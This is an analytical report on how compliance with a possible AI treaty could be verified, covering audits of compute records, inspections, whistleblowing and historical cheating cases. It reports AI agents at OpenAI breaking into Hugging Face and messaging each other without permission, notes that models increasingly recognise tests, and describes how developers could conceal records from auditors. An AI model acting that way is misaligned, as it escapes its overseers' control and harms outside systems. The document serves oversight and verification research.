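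National intelligence agencies can recruit insiders without the host state's cooperation. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. Recruiting insiders and interviewing scientists through inspectors interfere with each other, because a government that knows foreign spies are recruiting its scientists has a better excuse to watch everyone who talks to inspectors.

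### Could the AI report the breach?

If AI agents do most of the work on a forbidden project, they will process most of the evidence. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train their AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company that replaced employees with AI agents could then still have potential informants.

The weakness of using an AI model as an informant is that the developer controls it. The developer has the weights, so it could train the model not to report breaches. It also controls the network, so a report might never reach the verifier unless the verifier had installed a separate channel.

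Mistaken reports would be a problem even at an honest company. If its agents carried out a million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, the verifier would receive ten false reports daily from that company alone. Developers also have good reason to discourage agents from contacting outsiders on their own initiative. OpenAI's agents communicated with one another without permission during the incidents of summer 2026. A rule requiring agents to send messages without going through their operators would need very tight limits.

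Baker and colleagues reply that somebody would have to remove the reporting behaviour or decide not to install it, and that person could become a whistleblower. But if the job takes two engineers, adding them to a group of ten would raise the chance of a report within a year only from about 10 per cent to 11.

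## What can auditors and inspectors find?

An employee can tell a verifier which server to look at. Without such a tip, auditors and inspectors have to start from the developer's records, such as its list of chips, the log of jobs those chips ran and its electricity bills. They check these records for discrepancies with one another and with the developer's declaration.

### Who pays and who reads the findings

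An auditor hired by the company, an official from a national regulator or an inspector from a treaty body could read the records. Any of them might find the same gap in a log, but each would report it to different people.

| | Auditor hired by the company | National regulator | International inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer | Taxpayers, or fees from the industry | The treaty's member states |
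| Who grants access? | The developer, by contract | The law, which courts can enforce | The treaty, through the host government |
| Who receives the findings? | The developer's managers or board | The government | The treaty body and its members |
| Main weakness | Can lose the contract | May be shielding the developer | Depends on the host to open the door |

A regulator is best placed to catch a company that is deceiving its own government, because the regulator can search offices, demand documents and impose penalties. But if the government is shielding the company, other states will want an international inspector's findings. A hired auditor has the least power but may already work on site and know the company's systems, which an inspector on a two-day visit will not.

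Governments can also mix these arrangements. For example, a law could require the developer to pay for the audit while the regulator chooses the auditor and receives the report.

### An audit of one developer

Take the developer that trained a model on 20,000 chips for 35 days and declared only 14. Inspectors would ask for five sets of records:

1. **Chip inventory.** The company lists every chip's serial number and location. Inspectors pick chips from the list and look for them in the building, which exposes any that have gone elsewhere. They also pick chips in the building and look for them on the list, which exposes any the company never declared. If 200 of the 20,000 were missing, checking 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it.
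2. **Job-scheduler logs.** The scheduler is the program that shares out chips among the staff. Its log shows who asked for chips, how many, when and to run which program. As in compute accounting, the jobs, repairs and idle time should add up to all the time the chips had, nearly 17 million chip-hours.
3. **Model register.** This lists every model the company has kept, with a hash of its weights, the model it came from and its permitted uses. Each training job in the scheduler log should lead to an entry here or to a note that the team discarded the result.
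4. **Code history.** Inspectors check that the program each job ran appears in the history, that it is older than the job, and that it does what the job's description claims.
5. **Spending and power bills.** These include invoices for chips, repairs, training data and electricity.

The company now has to explain what its chips were doing during the other 21 days, and it could say they were idle. If a busy chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and an idle one 0.5, the declared run followed by 21 idle days would have used about 14,400 megawatt-hours. The electricity bill would show about 23,500 megawatt-hours, 63 per cent more.

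The company could say instead that the chips were serving customers. At the earlier rate of 50 million tokens per chip per day, they would have produced 21 trillion tokens. At $10 per million, that would have brought in $210 million, but the bank statements would not show that income.

Research is a better excuse, because no outsider pays for it or receives the results. But the company would need to fake records for 10 million chip-hours of work, equivalent to about 250,000 experiments of 40 chip-hours each. It could instead invent a few very large experiments, but inspectors would probably ask about those first and could run a replay check on them.

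### Which record would conflict with the declaration?

| Breach | Conflict | Outsider with a matching record |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported training | The power bill and scheduler log show 35 busy days, and the declared work fills only 14 | Electricity supplier |
| Prohibited fine-tuning | The scheduler log shows a week of training, but the register contains no resulting model | Usually none |
| Banned internal deployment | The register lists the model as awaiting a safety test, but server logs show staff using it for engineering | Possibly the body testing the model, if it holds a hash of the weights |
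| Hidden capability research | The code history contains a new training method, but the company registered no such project | Usually none |

The power bill is of little use for detecting the smaller breaches. A week of fine-tuning on 200 otherwise idle chips would add about 30 megawatt-hours, or 0.15 per cent of what the site uses in a busy month. Inspectors would do better to search the company's storage for weights not listed in the register. A 400-gigabyte copy of the whole model would be hard to miss, but they could overlook a 1.6-gigabyte adapter among millions of ordinary files.

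#### When the company controls all the records

A company that controls all its records can omit a fine-tuning job from them by removing it from the scheduler log, leaving the adapter off the register and keeping the code outside the main system. An auditor who only compares the records with one another will find nothing wrong, because they all have the same omission.

No outsider knowingly helps a developer that acts alone. This makes leniency useless, but it also means that the electricity supplier, chip seller, bank and customers hold honest records that the developer cannot edit. Those records are mostly totals, so they could expose 21 days of hidden computing on 20,000 chips but would rarely reveal the other three breaches.

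The verifier can get more detailed evidence by asking for a hash of the scheduler log and model register every night. The company would then have to falsify any records the same day, before sending the hash. To find a job that never went through the scheduler, the verifier would still need its own meters or network taps, or an inspector who could go to a server and demand to know what it was running.

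### The White House Accord

The leading AI developers in the United States are about to get outside auditors, though not for a treaty. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

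The accord set no dates at first. The White House published deadlines after a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
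| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim for a compliance review by an independent committee of the board |

The companies' pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The existing deadlines are also awkwardly ordered, since a company could hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against. Those standards are internal, and the people reviewing the company's compliance would sit on its own board.

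The controls also have a different purpose from a treaty. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes monitoring models so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could confirm that these controls work without adding up the company's chip-hours or asking what a fine-tuning job was for.

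A clean audit means little if nobody checks that the auditor was competent and looked in the right places. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells this kind of audit, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair.

Even so, the accord could be a useful start for a treaty. The signatories include all five developers in the compute table at the beginning, or their parent companies. If they keep their word, each will soon have an outside auditor under contract with some knowledge of its systems. A later agreement could widen the auditors' job and change who reads their findings. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and such a board could receive the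 auditors' reports directly.

### California and the case for verification

California based SB 53 on the idea of "trust but verify", which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Before deploying a leading model, a developer must publish a report that describes the role of any outside evaluators, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. The developer doesn't have to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside assessments, according to the California Assembly analysis, but legislators dropped the requirement before the bill passed.

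The American advocacy group ARI considers SB 53's lack of a robust requirement for third-party verification a serious weakness. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without one, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient", which the report based on the tobacco industry's success in distorting public understanding of smoking.

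Singer and colleagues are more sympathetic in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of SB 53. They accept that companies should design their own safety practices, because companies have most of the expertise, but they want government bodies to verify the results. They recommend that California build its capacity to evaluate AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. They think acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave the public exposed, so the law should first produce evidence.

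That is a sensible way to learn about new risks but a weaker basis for enforcing a treaty, because the government would mostly be checking evidence the company chose to produce.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the legal forum Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop advanced AI, as well as how they deploy it, in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audits. Constraints on development matter for a treaty because all four breaches can happen before a company releases anything.

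California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A new California bill, the Assure Act, would place third-party auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, as Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. If it passes, California's auditors would have a legal basis that the White House Accord does not give them.

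### Six days inside OpenAI

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The outside investigation that followed gives some idea of what inspectors can reconstruct from a company's records, although the break-in was not a treaty breach. The investigators had an easier task than a treaty inspector would, because OpenAI had invited them and did not try to hide the break-in from them.

#### What access they had

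Two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

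OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. OpenAI also set the dates they would cover, from 26 June to 13 July.

The original plan was a two-day visit. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and the investigators noted in a draft that this selection was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set, which led them to expand and revise their findings significantly. This suggests that inspectors should be wary of conclusions drawn from files selected by the company they are inspecting.

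#### What they established

The investigators worked out which models took part, how many agents were involved, the sequence of events and the agents' main reasons. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most of the others were copies of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators also checked how complete their evidence was by comparing two sets of records, much as an auditor would. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so they reconstructed the times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

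A treaty inspector could check whether a server log is complete by picking 100 answers that staff had received from a model and looking for each in the log. If ten were missing, the inspector would know the log was incomplete, even if the company claimed otherwise.

#### What they could not check

The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask OpenAI for data. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw nothing to suggest otherwise, but they could not look at the original storage.

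Under the agreed scope, METR also did not assess whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen during training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation that traced such behaviour to particular training runs could take weeks or months.

The three investigators could not read all the evidence because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of that model had taken part in the incident. The model made mistakes. For example, it missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. A treaty inspectorate would face a similar amount of material and should bring an AI model that the developer did not train.

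OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. Those details might matter most to a treaty inspector.

### Auditors depend on their clients

An auditor who reports a breach may lose that client, and possibly others who hear about it. METR has acknowledged a milder version of this pressure. It says it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, although it stands by its conclusions. The pressure existed even though METR was not paid and no one had accused the company of breaking a treaty.

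Qualified people also move between the organisations involved. Since working on the Carnegie study, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but an inspectorate that refused to hire anyone with industry ties would struggle to find staff who could read a scheduler log.

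The most direct remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them a fixed fee from it. A second team could repeat a sample of the audits, so that an auditor who missed something obvious would risk losing future work. These rules would help most under a national law. If the government were shielding the developer, it could appoint a friendly auditor, so the treaty body would have to assign the auditor instead.

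A right to publish also helps. In September 2026, Amodei promised Anthropic's embedded evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. They could also report what access they had been refused, as Ough (2026) describes in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*. A verifier who can't see a log might then at least be able to identify it publicly. This arrangement is better than the one METR had at OpenAI.

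A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can dismiss them. Ough describes evaluators' usual position at AI companies as limited, precarious and often remote. He also notes that OpenAI announced a Superalignment team in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. A law or treaty would have to guarantee evaluators' position for them to be useful against a developer that has decided to cheat.

### Inspections can expose secrets

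Developers have good reason to worry about inspectors seeing their code and training methods, because an inspector might pass a method to a competitor or a foreign government.

The verifier can reduce the risk by keeping sensitive material on site. Inspectors could search code on a machine in a guarded room and take away only the answers to questions both sides had agreed on. OpenAI let outsiders read unredacted transcripts on its premises, which shows that a leading developer can sometimes accept considerable exposure. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version.

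A treaty could provide for a full report to the verifier and a shorter one for the public. SB 53 already lets companies redact their published safety frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to FPF. Under a treaty, companies should be allowed to redact only the public version. If they could also redact the inspectors' version, a developer could classify the forbidden training method as a trade secret and remove it.

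These precautions would not prevent an inspector from remembering an idea. The treaty could bar inspectors from working for a rival developer for several years, though this would make recruitment even harder. An agreement would probably involve some leakage, and states would have to decide whether to accept it.

### Announced visits give time to prepare

If a developer knows that inspectors are coming on 1 March, it can stop the fine-tuning job on 28 February. Random timing makes this harder. If inspectors arrive unannounced on *k* randomly chosen days a year, and a breach lasts *L* days, the chance of at least one visit during the breach is

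1 − (1 − *L*/365)ᵏ.

| Breach | 12 visits a year | 52 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight experiment (1 day) | 3% | 13% |
| Week of fine-tuning (7 days) | 21% | 63% |
| Early use of a new model (14 days) | 37% | 87% |
| Undeclared large run (35 days) | 70% | 99% |

These are only the chances that inspectors would be in the building at the right time, and they would still have to notice the breach. They would need about 155 visits a year to have a 95 per cent chance of arriving during the week of fine-tuning, and a permanent office there would make as much sense as that many visits.

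Advance notice matters less when inspectors are looking for records. Within the 24 hours that the MIRI draft allows for opening a site, a developer could easily stop a job and delete the resulting adapter. But it could not change a scheduler log undetected if the verifier already had the log's hash, or erase readings from a power meter that the verifier owned and sealed. Surprise visits and verifier-controlled equipment therefore work best together. Readings from the equipment can identify a particular rack and hour, and inspectors can check the matching files before anyone has had time to invent an explanation.

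#### Refusing to open the door

A developer hiding a breach could also refuse to let the inspectors in. Suppose the fine for a breach is 30, as in the cartel example, and the fine for refusing an inspection is 5. If the developer expects inspectors to find the breach, it would save 25 by refusing. An honest developer might also refuse if it valued its secrets at more than 5, so inspectors could not treat a refusal as proof of guilt.

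The penalty for refusing an inspection should therefore be at least as large as the penalty for the most serious breach the inspection could have uncovered. A fine of 30 for refusal would remove the guilty developer's saving, but it might not be enough if the forbidden model were worth more than 30, because a delay of a few weeks could let the company finish training it. So the penalty should also include switching off the disputed chips until the inspectors have their answer.

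An honest developer needs a way to protect its secrets without incurring this penalty. It could have, say, 48 hours to offer another way of answering the inspectors' question, such as running their search program on its code while they watched. If the inspectors accepted, they would get their answer without reading the code. If the developer offered nothing, or the inspectors reasonably rejected its offer, the penalty would apply.

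## What happened when single organisations cheated before?

There is no AI treaty to break yet, so the nearest evidence comes from organisations that deceived inspectors in other fields. Employees exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, outside researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests, and South Korea itself disclosed secret uranium experiments at a state research institute.

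### Theranos

Theranos was a Californian start-up that claimed to have transformed blood testing with its own machine, the Edison. Tyler Shultz, whose grandfather sat on the board, had worked there for eight months when he emailed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, on 11 April 2014. He complained that the company had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. Holmes forwarded the email to the company's president, Sunny Balwani, whose reply belittled Shultz's mathematics and knowledge of laboratory science.

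People in fairly junior jobs could see the faults. According to KQED, Shultz said that results varied widely when staff re-ran the same blood, and that the company routinely dropped outlying values from its validation reports. Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, later testified that there were no rules about which values to drop. She also said that about 30 per cent of prostate cancer tests were inaccurate, according to MassDevice. Shultz found that Theranos ran its quality-control audits on equipment bought from other firms instead of on the Edison. He called the Edison's failure an "open secret" in an interview that Michigan Public (2022) published.

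Shultz then complained to New York State under an alias, and Theranos accused him of leaking trade secrets. Cheung also told the authorities what she had seen, according to her testimony in Dark Daily. Shultz, Cheung and a third insider, Adam Rosendorff, helped Wall Street Journal reporter John Carreyrou, who says he could not have broken the story without them.

Federal inspectors examined Theranos's laboratory in late 2015. In a later sanctions letter, CMS, the agency that regulates American clinical laboratories, called the inspection a "recertification and complaint survey", so it was partly a routine renewal and might have happened even if nobody had complained. One inspector testified that she reported problems to Balwani "every day" (Atkins, 2022, *Balwani Didn't Void Tests After Feds Flagged Issues, Jury Told*). In January 2016 the government told Theranos that its practices posed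 "immediate jeopardy to patient safety" (Nusca, 2016, *Theranos Practices ‘Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patient Safety,’ Government Says*). The inspectors had found that the company kept testing patients despite erratic quality control (Groden, 2016, *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality*).

In its reply to the inspection, Theranos listed several allegations on which CMS had made no findings, including that it had improperly hidden the laboratory that held its own machines. But a laboratory director who joined in March 2016 later voided every Edison test from 2014 and 2015. That affected an estimated 50,000 to 60,000 results, according to another Dark Daily report. The criminal case concerned investors, whom Holmes and Balwani had misled about the technology. An appeals court upheld their fraud convictions and a $452 million restitution order, most recently in Judge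 Nguyen's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025).

Two safeguards had failed before the inspectors arrived. Shultz's internal complaint went to the people he was complaining about. The company also ran its own quality checks, so it could choose which machine to check and which results to count.

### Volkswagen

Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides during the test but sometimes emitted 35 times that limit on the road. The deception lasted from about May 2006 to November 2015. This account comes from a Department of Justice statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted as true when it agreed to plead guilty.

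Insiders objected almost from the start. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software existed only to beat the test and that they could not use it as it was. That autumn, engineers took their objections to the supervisor in charge of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. The team argued about the project again in 2007. In 2012 some engineers suspected that the software was damaging the cars' exhaust systems, and two supervisors told them to destroy the document explaining their suspicion. All these objections stayed inside the company.

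In March 2014 Volkswagen staff learned of a West Virginia University study of the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, had emitted up to about 40 times the limit. The results did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, and for the next 17 months the company offered other explanations, such as driving patterns and technical faults. Regulators in California and Washington asked increasingly specific questions, ran their own tests and threatened not to approve the 2016 models.

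On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told California officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently during tests. The employee's supervisors had approved a script for the meeting that would have kept this hidden. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September. As the admission approached, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

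Even a suspicious regulator could trust a company too much. In January 2015 California refused to approve Audi's larger diesel cars until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi staff gave that assurance on 24 March, and California approved the cars the next day, but they also contained cheating software.

In February 2006, Volkswagen and its supplier Bosch reportedly agreed that only 35 chosen employees and contractors could use the software's advanced features (Cottrell 2016, *Bosch implicated in VW cheating*). If each of the 35 had an independent 1 per cent chance of telling a regulator in any given year, the chance of them all keeping quiet for nine years, as they seem to have done, would be only 4 per cent. For that chance to reach 50 per cent, each person's yearly chance of telling a regulator would have to be about 0.2 per cent. Some of the 35 may not have understood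 what the software was for, and colleagues do not decide independently. Still, an AI employee's chance of reporting a breach may be lower than the 1 per cent used as an illustration earlier if the company's managers have already overruled everyone who objected.

#### Did Volkswagen act alone?

Bosch supplied the engine control units and their software, and said at first that each carmaker was responsible for how it calibrated them. Later evidence about Bosch's role was mixed. German newspapers reported a 2007 letter in which Bosch warned Volkswagen not to use the software in normal driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen said to be warned years ago about illegal emissions tricks* (2015). That letter suggests Bosch wanted no part in cheating. Cottrell describes another letter from the same year, in which a Bosch employee reportedly advised Volkswagen to remove a description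 of the software's cheating function from its documentation. Volkswagen then left the passage out of the version it gave to American regulators. If that account is right, Bosch helped hide the breach.

The authorities never established whether Bosch knew what its customers would do with the software. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for negligence, according to DW's *Bosch pays 90-million-euro fine over diesel scandal* (2019). The same year, American states and territories alleged that Bosch had known, and it agreed to pay $98.7 million, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *AG Tong Announces Multistate Settlements with Fiat-Chrysler and Bosch over Defeat Devices* (2019). Bosch paid California another $25 million in 2022 without admitting anything, according to the California Attorney General's *Stipulation for Entry of Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction*.

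A second partner clearly knew about the scheme. IAV, a Berlin engineering company half owned by Volkswagen, pleaded guilty to conspiracy. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement*, IAV admits that one of its engineers agreed in November 2006 to help design the software and that a manager knew its purpose by 2008. Volkswagen's breach therefore strictly involved more than one organisation, although it would have looked like the work of one to any outsider in 2010.

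IAV could have confessed at any time in those years but did not. This is a poor test of leniency, because the antitrust policy does not cover emissions fraud and Volkswagen was IAV's largest customer. Still, IAV's silence suggests that regulators gain little from a partner that knows about the cheating unless they give it a reason or a duty to report it. California's settlement created such a duty for Bosch, which must tell the state within 30 days if it concludes that a carmaker is using its diesel software to cheat.

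An AI law could impose the same duty on cloud hosts, but that duty would not cover a developer that wrote its own software and ran it on its own chips.

### South Korea

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, to a few per cent for most power stations and far higher for weapons. An agreement in force since 1975 required South Korea to report its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let inspectors check it.

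In January, February and May 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute enriched uranium with lasers without reporting it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10.2 per cent and a maximum of 77 per cent. These figures come from the IAEA Director General's November 2004 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea*. According to South Korea, about 14 scientists took part and only the institute's president had authorised the work.

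The scientists needed hardly any new equipment because they already had lasers for a permitted project that separated other metals' isotopes (variants of an element with different weights). The Nautilus Institute's *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience* quotes an assessment that enriching a little uranium with the same equipment would have been very straightforward, since only the laser frequency differs.

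Inspectors asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, but the visits were voluntary and South Korea refused both times. In February 2004 the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of inspection rules, came into force for South Korea. Inspectors got into the centre in March, but the government would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration under the new rules. It kept saying that the laser programme used no nuclear material until it admitted otherwise in that declaration, on 23 August.

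An inspection team arrived a week later. Over several visits, inspectors interviewed scientists, took samples and put the dismantled equipment under seal. The first results from the enriched material agreed with the declared average of about 10 per cent, and a computer model of the experiment gave similar levels. The inspectors also found that the declaration had left out some of the work that turned uranium compounds into metal, including the production of metal later used in the laser experiments.

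South Korea said its government had learned of the enrichment only in June 2004. The IAEA repeated this claim without endorsing it and promised to investigate further. The refused visits could mean that officials were protecting the institute, or that the institute had misled them too. A foreign verifier examining an AI developer and its government would often face the same uncertainty.

The timing fits the earlier point that a lone offender confesses only when it fears detection, since the new rules gave inspectors much better access. A government that did not order the breach also has less to lose by reporting it. Confessing had few consequences. The Director General called the failures a "matter of serious concern" but also said the quantities were not significant, and the IAEA (2004) announced on 26 November that its board had concluded its discussion. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA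 Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that Iran was treated much more harshly for similar breaches. A treaty body that treated the first AI developer to confess leniently could expect the same complaint from the next one it punished.

### Comparing the cases

| | Theranos | Volkswagen | South Korea, 2000 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew | Managers who received complaints, and many laboratory staff | At least six supervisors, their engineers and IAV; Bosch's role is disputed | About 14 scientists and the institute's president, by South Korea's account |
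| How long it lasted | At least 2014 to 2015 | 2006 to 2015 | Five months of experiments, hidden for four more years |
| What first revealed it | Employees' complaints | Road tests by outside researchers | The state's own declaration |
| What confirmed it | A federal inspection | Regulators' tests and questions, an employee's disclosure, then the company's admission | Samples, interviews and computer modelling |
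| What had failed | Internal complaints and the company's own quality checks | The official test, the company's signed statements and internal objections | Earlier declarations, and visits that the state could refuse |

Confirmation was slow in all three cases, taking 21 months from Shultz's email to the government's warning letter, 17 months from the road study to Volkswagen's admission, and 20 months from the first refused visit to South Korea's declaration. Such a delay is tolerable if the aim is to punish fraud, but an AI developer could use a forbidden model throughout and train its successor before anyone established that the first one existed.

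### What carries over to AI developers

The South Korean experiments are the closest match to hidden capability research. The group was about as small as a secret research team might be, used equipment the institute already owned, and worked inside a larger, legal project. If each of the 14 people had the earlier 1 per cent chance of reporting per year, the chance of four years of silence would be 57 per cent, so such a secret could last without anyone being especially loyal.

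Volkswagen and Theranos both passed checks because they controlled what the checkers saw. Volkswagen's cars recognised the official emissions test, and AI models are increasingly able to recognise tests too. Theranos ran its audits on other firms' machines, much as a developer might give evaluators a safer model than the one its engineers use. The remedy for Volkswagen's cheating was to measure the cars in ordinary use. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to re-run a sample of real staff requests.

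The Volkswagen employee who spoke to regulators did so after outsiders had measured the emissions and while California was withholding approval for new cars. By then the secret was already coming out, which made talking safer and silence riskier. Similarly, an unexplained gap in an AI developer's compute could prompt employees who would never have come forward first to talk to a verifier, especially if the developer needed the verifier's approval for its next training run.

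### What does not carry over

The researchers who caught Volkswagen could test its cars without the company's permission, because anyone could get hold of one. Theranos's patients could have had their blood tested again elsewhere. But a developer could commit any of the four AI breaches without leaving evidence in anything an outsider can buy.

Nuclear work also leaves residues. In 1982 South Korean scientists dissolved irradiated uranium in another undeclared experiment, to study how to separate plutonium from it. In November 1997 the IAEA detected two particles that pointed to this work in samples from the radiation-shielded room where it had taken place. The scientists had dismantled their equipment 13 years earlier, and South Korea says no operating records or technical reports survive.

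Software can also leave traces, as Volkswagen's recovered documents show. But a developer could delete a fine-tuned adapter and overwrite the storage, and a verifier can measure the electric current a job draws only while the job is running, not 15 years later.

Even with physical evidence, the plutonium case took years to resolve. The IAEA treated the 1997 result cautiously because it had only recently begun routine sampling of such rooms. When it raised the matter in 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in 2003, and South Korea admitted the work in March 2004, more than six years after the first detection and almost 22 years after the experiment.

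### The cases nobody knows about

Cheating that stays hidden can't be studied, so every known case is one that was discovered. This distorts any lesson drawn from known cases, including the 30 whistleblower cases that Beri and Baker examined.

Suppose organisations commit 100 breaches. Half involve large groups and have a 90 per cent chance of coming to light, and half involve small groups and have a 10 per cent chance. On average, 50 breaches become public, and 45 of those involve large groups. Someone who studied only the public cases would conclude that nine breaches in ten need many people, when the true share is half. They would also overestimate how well whistleblowers expose breaches, because large groups contain more potential informants. A developer acting alone would try to keep its breach among those that never become public.

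South Korea provides a rare example from that group. After the IAEA began asking questions in 2004, South Korea disclosed an attempt at chemical enrichment that had ended in 1981, but only when inspectors asked about information from public sources. That experiment might still be unknown if the institute had never tried lasers.

When two detection methods work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many breaches both have missed. If whistleblowers reveal 20 breaches and inspectors find 20, with four on both lists, each method has caught a fifth of what the other caught. That suggests a total of about 100 breaches, of which 64 remain undetected. The estimate is too low if inspectors use whistleblowers' tips to decide where to look, because the lists then overlap more than they would by chance. It is also too low if both methods tend to miss the same breaches,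 such as those that involve only a few loyal people and a few chips.

Inspectors may be unable to confirm the scale of a breach even after a full confession. South Korea told the IAEA that it had made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s, and the records it supplied agreed with that figure. The inspectors could not confirm it because the institute had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.
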